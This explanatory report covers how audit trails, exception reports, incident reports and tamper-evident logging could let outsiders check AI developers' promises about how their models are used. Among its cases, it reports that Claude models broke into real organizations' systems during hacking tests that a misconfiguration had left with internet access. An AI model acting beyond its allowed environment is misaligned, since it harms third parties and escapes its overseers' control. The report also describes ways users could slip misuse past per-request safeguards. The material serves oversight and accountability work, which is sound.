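# How audit trails, exception reports and incident reports can verify AI developers' commitments

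## What it takes to check a promise about how AI is used

Companies that build large AI models publish rules about how people may use them. For example, the rules may forbid customers from using a model to design a weapon or track someone's movements. Some government contracts contain similar limits. Developers also make promises about how they will use their own models and what they will do with users' conversations. All of these are usage commitments, meaning public or contractual promises by a developer about which uses of its AI it will allow.

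Most of the activity that these promises cover takes place out of public view, so an outsider needs evidence to know whether a developer keeps its word. Three kinds of record can supply some. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did what with a system, kept so that others can check it later. An exception report is a periodic count of exceptions and breaches by type, without details of individuals. An exception here is a departure from a published rule that the developer has approved for a particular customer or case, and a breach is a use that a commitment forbids and no approved exception covers. An incident report describes one harmful or nearly harmful event and is sent to an authority or published.

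### Kinds of usage commitment

The most familiar usage commitment is a rule for all customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who uses its Claude models, forbids tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, movements, communications or online activity. The ban also covers analyzing previously collected data. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly ban monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorization.

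Companies revise rules like these. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen revisions since February 2021, the latest effective 20 November 2026, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, dates Anthropic's current text to 12 November 2026. A checker therefore has to judge a conversation from October by the rules in force then. Both companies also reserve the right to make exceptions. OpenAI may grant them case by case, each for one approved partner, use and set of conditions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. The same request can break the rules for one customer but not for another, so a checker needs the list of exceptions to tell which. Anthropic's ban on tracking people also doesn't cover tracking they have agreed to, such as fraud screening on a bank account, and the transcript of a conversation may not show whether they agreed.

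A clause in a single contract binds only one customer. For example, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause from the company's contract with the Pentagon that prohibits deliberately using the system to spy on Americans in the United States.

Some promises cover a developer's internal use of its own models, which matters because companies often run their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of safety goals, includes preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself". By 1 January 2027, the company wants to have comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. In the constitution it wrote to shape Claude's character, Anthropic states that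 it has internal mechanisms meant to stop its own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways. It hopes to strengthen its policies so that outsiders can more easily trust its conduct, which suggests that they cannot easily do so now.

A promise about handling data concerns what the developer keeps. Under zero data retention, the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of former roadmap items, the company offers this to many customers, but offering it to all of them would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. Keeping this promise makes the others harder to verify, because the developer gives up much of the evidence it would need to show that the same customer did not track anyone.

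### Where the idea came from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gave the fullest early argument for making AI developers' promises checkable. It began by arguing that the ethics principles AI companies had widely adopted were not binding, and that people outside a company were poorly placed to judge whether its conduct matched them. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes.

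Brundage and colleagues focus their paper on verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be shown false and which people can support or challenge with evidence. Their examples include a promise to follow stated protocols for using data and a promise not to create or sell AI systems intended to cause harm. Both would count as usage commitments today. The paper uses "verify" loosely, to mean providing evidence that makes a claim more or less likely to be true, and does not require mathematical proof. Brundage and colleagues concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all. They also found that developers' claims were often too vague to assess with the little information companies made public. Researchers who later scored companies on their 2023 commitments to the White House faced the same shortage of information.

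The report makes ten recommendations, including one on audit trails and one on sharing incidents. It defines an audit trail as "a traceable log of steps in system operation", which may also cover design and testing. It cites as a precedent the flight data recorder on a commercial aircraft, which captures several types of data every second. AI systems had no audit trails as mature as this, and Brundage and colleagues wanted standards bodies to work out audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses. They also wanted developers to share incidents, defined as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm.

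An audit trail of AI use is harder to build and use than an aircraft's flight recorder, because it has to reveal unknown events as well as explain known ones. Investigators open a flight recorder when they already know that a plane has crashed. But if a customer gets a chatbot to work out where a former partner now lives, the developer may never learn that there was anything to investigate.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter follow-up in *Science*, explained how the mechanisms depend on one another. Developers must first document their processes and what their systems do, so that outside auditors have something to audit. An auditor with access to this restricted information can then either vouch for the developer's claims or release the information in anonymized or aggregated form. Aggregated release is close to an exception report,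 which is not among the ten recommendations of 2020. Avin and colleagues add that audits increase trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences.

Avin and colleagues also explain that companies hold incidents back because disclosing their own failures damages their reputations, and they cannot count on competitors to disclose theirs. They suggest that developers report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators make reporting compulsory.

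Some of this has since appeared in developers' own documents. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships list audit logs among the technical mechanisms that could supplement government oversight of a high-risk deployment, where the risk warrants it.

### From the event to the report

Whichever record a check relies on, it depends on a chain of five steps.

1. **The event happens.** Someone uses the model in a way that the commitment forbids.
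2. **The system records it.** The entry has to contain enough detail to show what the use was. A bare note that customer X sent a request at noon will not do.
3. **The record survives intact.** Nobody deletes or alters the entry before a checker reaches it, and the retention period does not run out first.
4. **Someone finds the event in the record.** A person or a program has to look, and has to recognize a breach on seeing one.
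5. **Someone reports it.** The finding reaches an authority, the public or a published total.

Losses along the chain compound. If each of the four steps after the event keeps 90% of the events that reach it, about 66% reach the report (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If any step keeps none, no events reach the report, however well the other steps work. For example, a developer could store every session in a log that nobody can alter, never search it, and report zero breaches every quarter.

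A case from 2026 shows that an event can go unnoticed for months even when it has been recorded. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, broke into the real systems of three organizations. The test machines were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The earliest break-in dated from April. Transcripts of the incidents survived, but nobody found the break-ins until about three months later, in late July, when a disclosure by OpenAI about its own models prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. The review found all three incidents by its second day, and Anthropic published its account within a week of that.

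The count rose from three to four after a later and far larger search, which The Next Web covers in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A search gives a minimum count, because a wider or better search could find more cases.

### Existence and completeness

Financial auditors have long distinguished between existence, meaning that what the books show is real, and completeness, meaning that the books show everything they should. To test existence, an auditor picks a ledger entry, such as a sale, and looks for the invoice and delivery note behind it. To test completeness, the auditor works in the opposite direction, starting with a delivery note from the warehouse and looking for the matching ledger entry. Checking more ledger entries wouldn't help test completeness, because a sale that nobody entered isn't among them.

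The same holds for records of AI use. Suppose an entry in a developer's log shows a customer asking the model to track someone. A checker can test whether the entry is genuine by comparing it with the customer's account and the customer's own records. To test whether similar entries are missing, the checker needs a source independent of the log. Billing data might work. If a customer paid for a million sessions and the log holds 900,000, then 100,000 are missing, though the billing data would not show what happened in them.

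People who suffer harm can also be an outside source, but they often don't know they were harmed. In the 2026 hacking tests, the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so a checker who started by asking for victims would have found none.

A developer that regularly publishes its incidents gives some evidence that it finds and acknowledges them. But Brundage and colleagues wrote that showing it has published all of them would take additional mechanisms.

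Proving that a breach never happened is much harder than proving that one did. A single authentic log entry can prove a breach, even if the rest of the log is unreliable. To prove that there was no breach, a developer has to show that the system recorded every session, that every record survived, that the search of those records would have caught any breach, and that the people who ran the search reported everything they found. Most usage commitments require this harder proof because they are promises that something will not happen.

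A developer can make the narrower statement that it found no breaches, and report which records it searched, what share of all use they cover, and how many planted test cases its method caught. This is weaker than saying that a breach never happened, but it is evidence in the sense that Brundage and colleagues had in mind, and an outsider can ask for the numbers behind it. "We are aware of no breaches" is much weaker, because a developer that has never looked can truthfully say it.

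### An invented example

An imaginary developer has a usage policy that forbids customers to track individuals with its model. It handles 100 million sessions a quarter, where a session is one continuous exchange between a user and the model. It has approved five exceptions to the rule, each for a particular customer and purpose. During the quarter, 100 sessions breach the rule, and neither the developer nor the people tracked know about them.

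The breaches amount to one session in a million. They may look just like sessions under the five exceptions in the log, because those customers are also tracking people, and only the list of approvals distinguishes the two. Suppose the developer's staff read a random 1 percent of all sessions, or a million transcripts. Each breach has a 99 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so even if the staff recognized every breach they read, the chance that they would find none of the 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent.

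A complete exception report for the quarter would list 5 exceptions and 100 breaches. If the developer searches badly or not at all, it will in good faith publish 5 exceptions and 0 known breaches. It can count the exceptions from the approvals in its own files, but the accuracy of its breach count depends on how well it records AI use and stores and searches those records.

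## What an audit trail of AI use records, and what it leaves out

To check a developer's commitment about how its models are used, an auditor would need to combine four logs: what customers asked the model to do, how the developer's filters responded, which exceptions the developer approved, and what its own staff and internal models did. Different teams may keep these logs in different formats, and another company may hold some of the entries.

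### The four logs

A full entry in the request log records the account, the time, the model version, the prompt, the output and any tool calls. Tool calls are the model's instructions to other software, such as to search the web or run a program. Together, these records can prove that a particular account asked for something and got it. Tool calls matter more as models work on their own for longer, because a prompt as short as "find out where she goes on Tuesdays" can set off dozens of searches that break the rules.

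An audit trail entry ties AI use only to an account, which can belong to a company with thousands of employees or to an app whose users the developer has never dealt with. Some fields in an entry are also much weaker evidence than others. Providers count the tokens (short chunks of text) in each request so that they can bill for it. The count can show that a customer used a model heavily, but it can't distinguish a request to track an ex-husband from an equally long request to plan a holiday.

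The safeguard log records the results of the developer's classifiers, programs that sort text by the kind of harm it might involve. Each entry should give the score, whether the system blocked the exchange and whether a person looked at it afterwards. An entry can prove that the developer's software flagged an exchange on a certain date, which matters if the company later denies knowing about it. The lack of an entry proves little, because the classifier may have missed the exchange or the developer may have turned the classifier off for that customer. So the log also needs to show which classifiers were on for each customer, and when.

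The approval log records who granted each exception, to which customer, why, on what conditions and until when. It is probably the shortest of the four and the easiest to keep complete.

Checking a developer's promises about its own conduct requires a log that covers both staff who read customers' conversations and employees and AI agents who use the company's models for its own work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a record of staff access for its most capable models: only a small group of approved reviewers can read the conversations it keeps, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. Records of internal model use need the same fields as the request log, plus the employee and the project. Their completeness is harder to test because there are no customer invoices to compare them with.

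### Joining technical events with human decisions

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a format that puts technical events and human decisions into one time-ordered record. Software writes some entries, for example when a company deploys a model or changes its settings, or when a request triggers a guardrail. People write the others. An "Approval" authorizes something, such as releasing a model to more users. A "RiskWaiver" permits a departure from a standard control, limited in time or scope. An "Attestation" is a statement about, for example, licensing or compliance with a policy. Each entry written by a person names who is responsible, gives the reason or statement, and lists the systems it applies to and any conditions.

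All entries share a core set of fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model and the deployment. A checker can use these identifiers to link entries. For example, if a waiver lets a customer track its delivery drivers until 30 June, a checker can pull up the customer's sessions and flag any that tracked a driver after that date as a breach. The core fields don't include the purpose of a request, so a developer that wanted to record it would have to add a field.

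Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version in Python. For each request to a live model, it records the time, the delay and a hash of the request and the response, with an optional short preview that an operator can redact. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a text. Checkers can use it to confirm that a transcript they are given is the original, but they can't recover the transcript from it.

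This suits the investigations Ojewale and colleagues had in mind. In one of their examples, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank needs to find out which version was live and who had approved it. The customer has already complained, so the bank knows which conversation to look at. To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to log metadata rather than raw text. But the text is needed to tell whether a customer used a system to track someone, so a trail that follows this advice could show who approved the system but not what people did with it. They also caution that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

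### What providers keep now

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated how ready each was on a four-point scale, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon, as it stood on 22 May 2026. Fifteen had a basis in commercial systems already in production, including token counts, request tracing by account, output filters and ways to suspend a customer. Two more were about two or three years off, two needed perhaps five to ten years of research, and one was speculative.

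A second rater scored seven of the twenty items, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74, but seven items are too few for a firm figure. The "in production" rating also requires only that a major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use. It doesn't establish whether the resulting records are complete or whether an outsider could trust them.

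Retention periods differ by provider and product. The table draws on OpenAI's documentation for its API (the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model), Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic's help page for enterprise plans and, for Google, Ansari.

| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and outputs | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
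| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for most features | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; no abuse log for audio transcription |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged content; up to 7 years for its classifier scores |
| Anthropic enterprise plans | Indefinitely by default | The customer can set a shorter period |
| Google Vertex AI | 90 days for abuse monitoring | 60 days for certain advanced models |

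Default settings also affect what gets recorded. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs are on by default, and a customer needs OpenAI's approval to change that. According to Ansari, Google always logs administrative activity but logs data access only if the customer enables it.

Under rules like those for Anthropic's API, a conversation that classifiers flag can stay on file for two years, while an unflagged one is normally deleted within a month. A developer that builds a better classifier in the autumn therefore can't run it on unflagged conversations from the spring. The scores of flagged conversations can stay on file for seven years, so after the second year a checker might find a high score but no text to check it against.

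Anthropic took about three months to notice the 2026 break-ins by Claude models, but it still had the transcripts. If they had been ordinary, unflagged API traffic, the earliest would have been deleted two months before Anthropic noticed the break-ins.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the log contains no text. OpenAI grants this only by approval, and customers who have it are responsible for making sure their users follow the rules. OpenAI still collects account, billing and usage data. It also keeps any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings.

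In 2026 both companies concluded that judging each request separately could miss serious misuse, but they responded differently. Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform for Mythos-class models, its most capable ones, even if the customer has zero data retention for other models. It says some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards.

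OpenAI responded with a system called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, but no text. The customer sees the full alert and may choose to share more.

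OpenAI has also reserved the right to keep more text in two ways. It can tell a customer that a model is no longer eligible for zero retention, then store the text in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also let staff read whatever its classifiers flag.

An alert may well be enough to stop misuse in progress, but it is weaker as evidence. Suppose OpenAI reported twelve serious surveillance alerts in a quarter. An auditor checking whether these were real breaches would have to ask the customers for the transcripts, and a customer that had been tracking people would have good reason to refuse. Under Anthropic's rule, there are transcripts to check, but those of unflagged conversations are kept for only 30 days, and keeping transcripts reduces privacy.

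### Clouds, private servers and open weights

Many customers buy access to a model from a cloud company instead of its developer. Anthropic explains that if they use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data retained under the 30-day rule stays with Amazon or Google. Those companies, not Anthropic, then hold the evidence for checking Anthropic's promise. But Anthropic itself handles the data retained from Claude Platform on AWS, so the name of the cloud isn't enough to tell who holds the data.

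Cloud companies add their own rules. According to Ansari, Google logs prompts and responses for designated models for 60 days, whatever the model's developer does, and runs its own classifier for child abuse material on images customers send to Claude. Google also offers request-and-response logs for other companies' models, but these work only with certain regional connections. They go into a database table the customer owns, so the fullest record of a session may belong to the customer whose conduct is in question.

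When a customer runs the model on its own machines, the developer may have no record of its use. The contract could require the customer to keep logs and hand them over, but these would be self-reports. Ansari examined this problem by rating each of the twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the user, and the fine-tuner who retrains it. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, but none was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

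Three of the twenty measures gave partial protection against the state-level deployer: rate limits, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it is running. The other seventeen were inadequate, most of them because a state can run the model on its own infrastructure, away from the platform that does the metering and filtering.

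The ratings against adversaries are largely one researcher's judgement, since the second rater checked readiness. But the result for the state-level deployer doesn't depend much on the exact scores, because a log on the provider's platform can't record sessions that never reach the platform.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder still to audit, because the developer may not know who has a copy. A licence might forbid tracking people, but, as Ansari points out, a model running on a personal computer can't be monitored from any shared place. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. Ansari's fallback is to govern the chips that models run on. That may help with uses that need a data centre, but tracking one person doesn't need one.

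### Context that no log contains

Even a log of every word exchanged with an AI system may not show whether the use was legitimate. Suppose a customer uploads two weeks of location data from a phone and asks when its owner is usually out. The customer could be a burglar, or a daughter whose father has dementia and agreed to share his location. Both might type the same prompt, and the log would not include any consent the father gave in conversation or on a paper form.

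People who know the rules can also leave their purpose out of their requests, or split the job into parts that each look innocent. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together may amount to an attempted cyberattack. Reviewing sessions together helps only if they are in the same log, and a careful user can spread them across several companies.

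A model's written reasoning, if the provider keeps it, might include a guess about what the user was trying to do. That guess could be wrong, and Ansari notes that such reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The log also ends with the output, so it can show that a customer received a list of addresses but not whether anyone then went to them.

### Axon's Draft One

Sometimes a record is missing because the vendor designed the product that way. Axon, which sells body cameras and software to police, makes a product called Draft One that turns audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, sign a statement confirming this, and then use the text in the official report.

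The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, studied Axon's manuals and records from police departments and found that Draft One kept no copy of the original draft. If an officer pasted the text into another company's records system, the draft disappeared when the window closed. An Axon product manager said this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys' offices.

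Draft One's audit trail recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. This could prove that the officer had used the tool, but not that the officer had corrected anything. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of the reports that used Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure line in each report and could search for the words. EFF also found that Axon was tracking internally which reports used Draft One, while police departments had no such list.

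California responded with SB 524, a law that requires police to disclose on a report that they used AI to write it. They must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, according to a California State Senate press release, and record who created the report and which footage it relied on. The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*.

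Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature for keeping original drafts, which the company scheduled for December 2025 because of new legislation. The feature is off by default, so each police agency has to turn it on. The guide also describes a report that lists use of the tool across an agency, which addresses one of EFF's complaints. The audit trail includes the type of incident the officer entered, so a supervisor can spot an officer who was denied a draft because the case was a felony and then relabelled it to get one.

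A defence lawyer who has both the first draft and the final report can see what the officer changed, but may not be able to tell where a statement in the first draft came from. Before the tool writes the draft, the officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Axon doesn't store these details, and the audit trail shows only that the officer supplied some. If the first draft says the suspect made a threatening gesture, the stored record won't show whether the AI inferred this from the audio or the officer added it.

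### Testing the invented commitment

The imaginary developer from earlier forbids its customers to track individuals, has approved five exceptions, and doesn't know about 100 breaches among the quarter's 100 million sessions. To judge any one session, a checker would need these fields:

| Question | Field | Would the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the request? | Account | Usually, but the account may be an app or a reseller |
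| Which rules applied? | Time of request and version of the policy | Yes, if it keeps old versions of the policy |
| What did the customer ask for and get? | Prompt, output and tool calls | For about 30 days; not at all under zero data retention |
| Did a safeguard react? | Classifier score and action taken | Often, but a missed breach leaves no flag |
| Were the filters on? | Safeguard settings for that customer at that time | Only if it logs changes to the settings |
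| Was there an exception? | Approval, with scope and end date | Yes, if staff record every approval |
| Did the person agree to be tracked? | Evidence of consent | No |
| What was the tracking for? | Stated purpose | Only if it asked the customer |

Suppose 20 of the 100 breaches came from customers with zero data retention and 10 came through a cloud company that keeps its own logs. The developer would have had the text of the other 70. If those 70 were spread evenly over a 90-day quarter and the developer keeps text for 30 days, it would still have the text of about 23 on the final day. Even a perfect search of the log on that day would miss 77 of the 100 breaches. A developer that searched every week could check the text of all 70 without keeping anything longer.

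The audit trail would still not record consent or purpose. The developer could ask customers to state a purpose before they use the model on location data, and keep their answers. Some customers would lie, but a checker could compare a stated purpose of "fleet management" with a session about one woman's phone.

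## How a record is protected against alteration and omission

Even if an auditor finds no breaches in a developer's log, some may have occurred. Someone may have changed or deleted entries before the audit, or the breaches may never have been logged. Cryptographers have well-tested defences against tampering that take few resources to run. Unlogged events are much harder to detect, and most methods for detecting them are still prototypes or proposals.

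### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and there should be no practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

To protect a whole log this way, an auditor would have to keep a hash for every entry. A hash chain cuts that to one. Each time the developer adds an entry, it computes a new link from the previous link and the new entry:

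link *n* = H(link *n*−1, hash of entry *n*)

H is the hash function. Changing entry 5 changes link 5, which changes link 6, and so on to the end. An auditor who holds only the latest link can recompute the chain from the start and detect a change anywhere in it.

A developer that alters an entry can recalculate every later link in the hash chain and present a chain that looks intact. The chain therefore reveals the change only if someone outside the company already holds one of the links the developer replaced. Checking a single entry is also slow, because the developer has to supply the hashes of all later entries. In a log of 100 million entries, that means 50 million hashes on average, or 1.6 GB.

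### Merkle trees

Merkle trees, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised, make the proof much shorter. The developer hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The tree below covers a log of eight entries. The label "3–4" marks the hash that covers entries 3 and 4.

```
                  root
            /              \
         1–4                5–8
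       /     \            /     \
    1–2      3–4       5–6      7–8
    / \      / \       / \      / \
   1   2    3   4     5   6    7   8
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the developer supplies the entry and three hashes, which cover entry 4, entries 1–2 and entries 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with hash 4 to get hash 3–4, combines that with hash 1–2 to get hash 1–4, and combines that with hash 5–8 to get the root. If this root matches the one the auditor already holds, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it.

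Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁷ is about 134 million, the proof for a log of 100 million entries needs at most 27 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they come to 864 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the auditor saved the root, hash 1–4, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight entries, the developer supplies hash 5–8, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If the result is the new root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If somebody had altered entry 2, the new tree would contain a different hash 1–4, and the developer could not produce a hash that combines with the old root to give the new one. Proofs for other log sizes can require more hashes, but a log of 100 million entries never requires more than 28, or 896 bytes.

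The developer also signs each root, along with the time and the number of entries, using a private key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If two signed roots contradict each other, the developer can't plausibly deny having issued both.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) shows how to use such trees when nobody trusts the log's keeper. Earlier designs used hash chains, so auditors had to examine every event between two checks. For a log of 80 million events, proving that one event was included might take 800 MB with a hash chain, but took about 3 KB with their prototype. The prototype could log 1,750 events a second on a single processor core.

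Crosby and Wallach also designed a way to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted. A developer that erases ordinary transcripts after 30 days could use it to show that it had erased only what the rule allowed, though the proof could not restore the deleted text.

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system for catching fraudulent website certificates. A certificate is an authority's signed statement of a website's identity, so a criminal who obtained one for a bank's site could impersonate the bank. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe how authorities submit their certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for certificates for its site that it didn't request. The log returns a signed receipt that commits its operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time.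 Anyone who holds the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke that commitment.

An AI developer could issue a receipt for every request in the same way. A customer in a dispute could then use the receipt to prove that the developer had dropped an entry. But a customer who had used the model to track someone would have no reason to keep the receipt. The person tracked couldn't check the log either, because logs of AI conversations are private, unlike the public logs that a bank can search for its own name.

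### Why outsiders need copies of the root

A dishonest developer could keep two logs, one with every session and one without the breaches. Each would have its own tree, with a valid signed root and valid proofs. The developer could show the full log to a customer and the incomplete one to a regulator, and neither would notice unless they compared roots.

Certificate Transparency has the same weakness. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator could show different versions of it to different people, and their specification leaves the solution to others. Crosby and Wallach require whoever adds an entry to pass the resulting root to auditors immediately. Their scheme needs at least one auditor who can't be corrupted, and some auditor has to check every root, because a log's operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries under it.

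A more practical arrangement uses witnesses, independent parties that each check that a new root extends the last one they saw and then sign it. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, a checker can refuse to trust a root until enough witnesses have signed it. A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, a log of this kind, pointed out that if two groups rely on entirely separate witnesses, the log could show each group a different tree without anyone noticing. A regulator and a civil-liberties group checking the same AI developer would therefore want some witnesses in common.

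AI developers could protect their records using existing specifications. transparency.dev's *what 2025 holds for certificate transparency and the transparencydev ecosystem* describes general-purpose ones for signed roots, logs of arbitrary entries and witnessing, all of which grew out of Certificate Transparency.

How often the developer sends out roots also matters. If it sends one only on the last day of each month, it can rewrite anything recorded that month until then.

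### Designs for AI systems

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents, which may take thousands of actions in a single task. The paper's system records what the agent proposed to do, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed as a result. It links the events in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and writes each tree's root to a public blockchain, where the operator can't change it.

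The design was tested by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows how often the system detected the tampering as each layer was added.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With roots on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

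The chain did not reveal changes to the last event because no later link depended on it. Only the outside copy of the roots revealed a second version of the log.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The timings come mainly from artificial workloads, plus 38 events from real coding tasks. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that writing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per session, the invented developer with 100 million sessions a quarter would spend about $2,300 a quarter on the low-cost network and store 51 GB of records. Agents would generate many events per session, but even 50 per session would be a small expense for a company of that size.

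The design also separates the proof from the content. The system encrypts each event under its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events without revealing the rest. If the operator loses the encrypted content, the root still proves that a record existed, but nobody can read the record.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, asks when a log entry counts as saved. A computer usually holds new data in memory before writing it to permanent storage, and a crash in between erases it. If an AI system answers a request before the log entry reaches storage, a crash can erase the entry after the answer has been sent. Beshane's prototype therefore issues a signed receipt for each decision to allow or block a request, showing whether the record had reached storage. Without this receipt, a developer could blame any missing entry on a crash.

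The prototype is much slower when it waits for each record to be stored. On one Apple computer, it handled 27,193 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds when it didn't wait, and about 242 a second with a delay of 16 milliseconds when it did. Adding parallel workers didn't help, because each record has to wait its turn for a sequence number. When the system restarts, it rejects a log with a gap in the sequence numbers.

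The invented developer averages about 13 sessions a second, so if each session produced one entry, one machine could wait for each entry to be stored. At 20 entries per session, the average would be about 257 entries a second, slightly more than the prototype handled. A user who waits several seconds for an answer would not notice another 16 milliseconds.

Beshane also warns that a hash doesn't hide predictable content. If a log contains the hash of a phone number, anyone can hash every possible phone number until one matches.

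The size of a record can also reveal what it contains, because a long record may indicate a medical scan or a detailed clinical note. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) addresses this by making every signed record the same size. Producing one took 28 microseconds on a single processor thread, again with artificial data. Kao works for a company that has applied for patents on parts of the design, but the Agent Flight Recorder's timing is similar. Processing time is not a good reason for a developer to do without a tamper-evident log.

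### Attesting that the software logs everything

None of these designs can detect whether an event ever reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. If a developer sends one customer's requests through a server that doesn't log, the tree will still pass every test.

One remedy is attestation by the server's hardware, which could work like this:

1. The developer publishes the code that handles requests, including the part that writes a log entry before any answer leaves the machine. Outsiders inspect it and compute the hash of the finished program.
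2. When a server starts, a security component in its hardware hashes the program that it loads and signs the hash with a built-in key.
3. The checker compares the signed hash with the published one. If they match, the server is running the program that the outsiders inspected.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, using attestation for the software that an agent's actions pass through. The checker would no longer have to trust the operator to leave logging switched on, but would have to trust the hardware, its maker and the secrecy of the signing key. The inspectors would also have to be right that the program logs every request. Attestation covers only the servers that the checker knows about, so a developer could still run another copy of the model on an undeclared server.

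Some AI chips on the market already have confidential computing features, which encrypt data and verify some of what runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that these features did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. The paper proposes going further by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out and signs claims about it. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its signing key. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say that early ones might have to compromise on security.

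In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that security features inside chips could give the fullest view of what the chips do. But they found unsolved technical problems, including how to trust the hardware suppliers, and expect that a determined cheater could get around these features until research is much further along. They were considering governments trying to deceive each other. An auditor checking whether a company left logging on by default could learn something useful from hardware with weaker security.

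### Re-running logged requests

An auditor can also take a random sample of requests from the log, run them again on a trusted machine and compare the answers with those in the log. This tests whether the model named in the log produced the logged output. Suppose a developer promises that all customers get a model trained to refuse surveillance requests, but secretly gives one customer a version that doesn't refuse. If the log names the standard model, re-running that customer's surveillance requests would give different answers from those logged.

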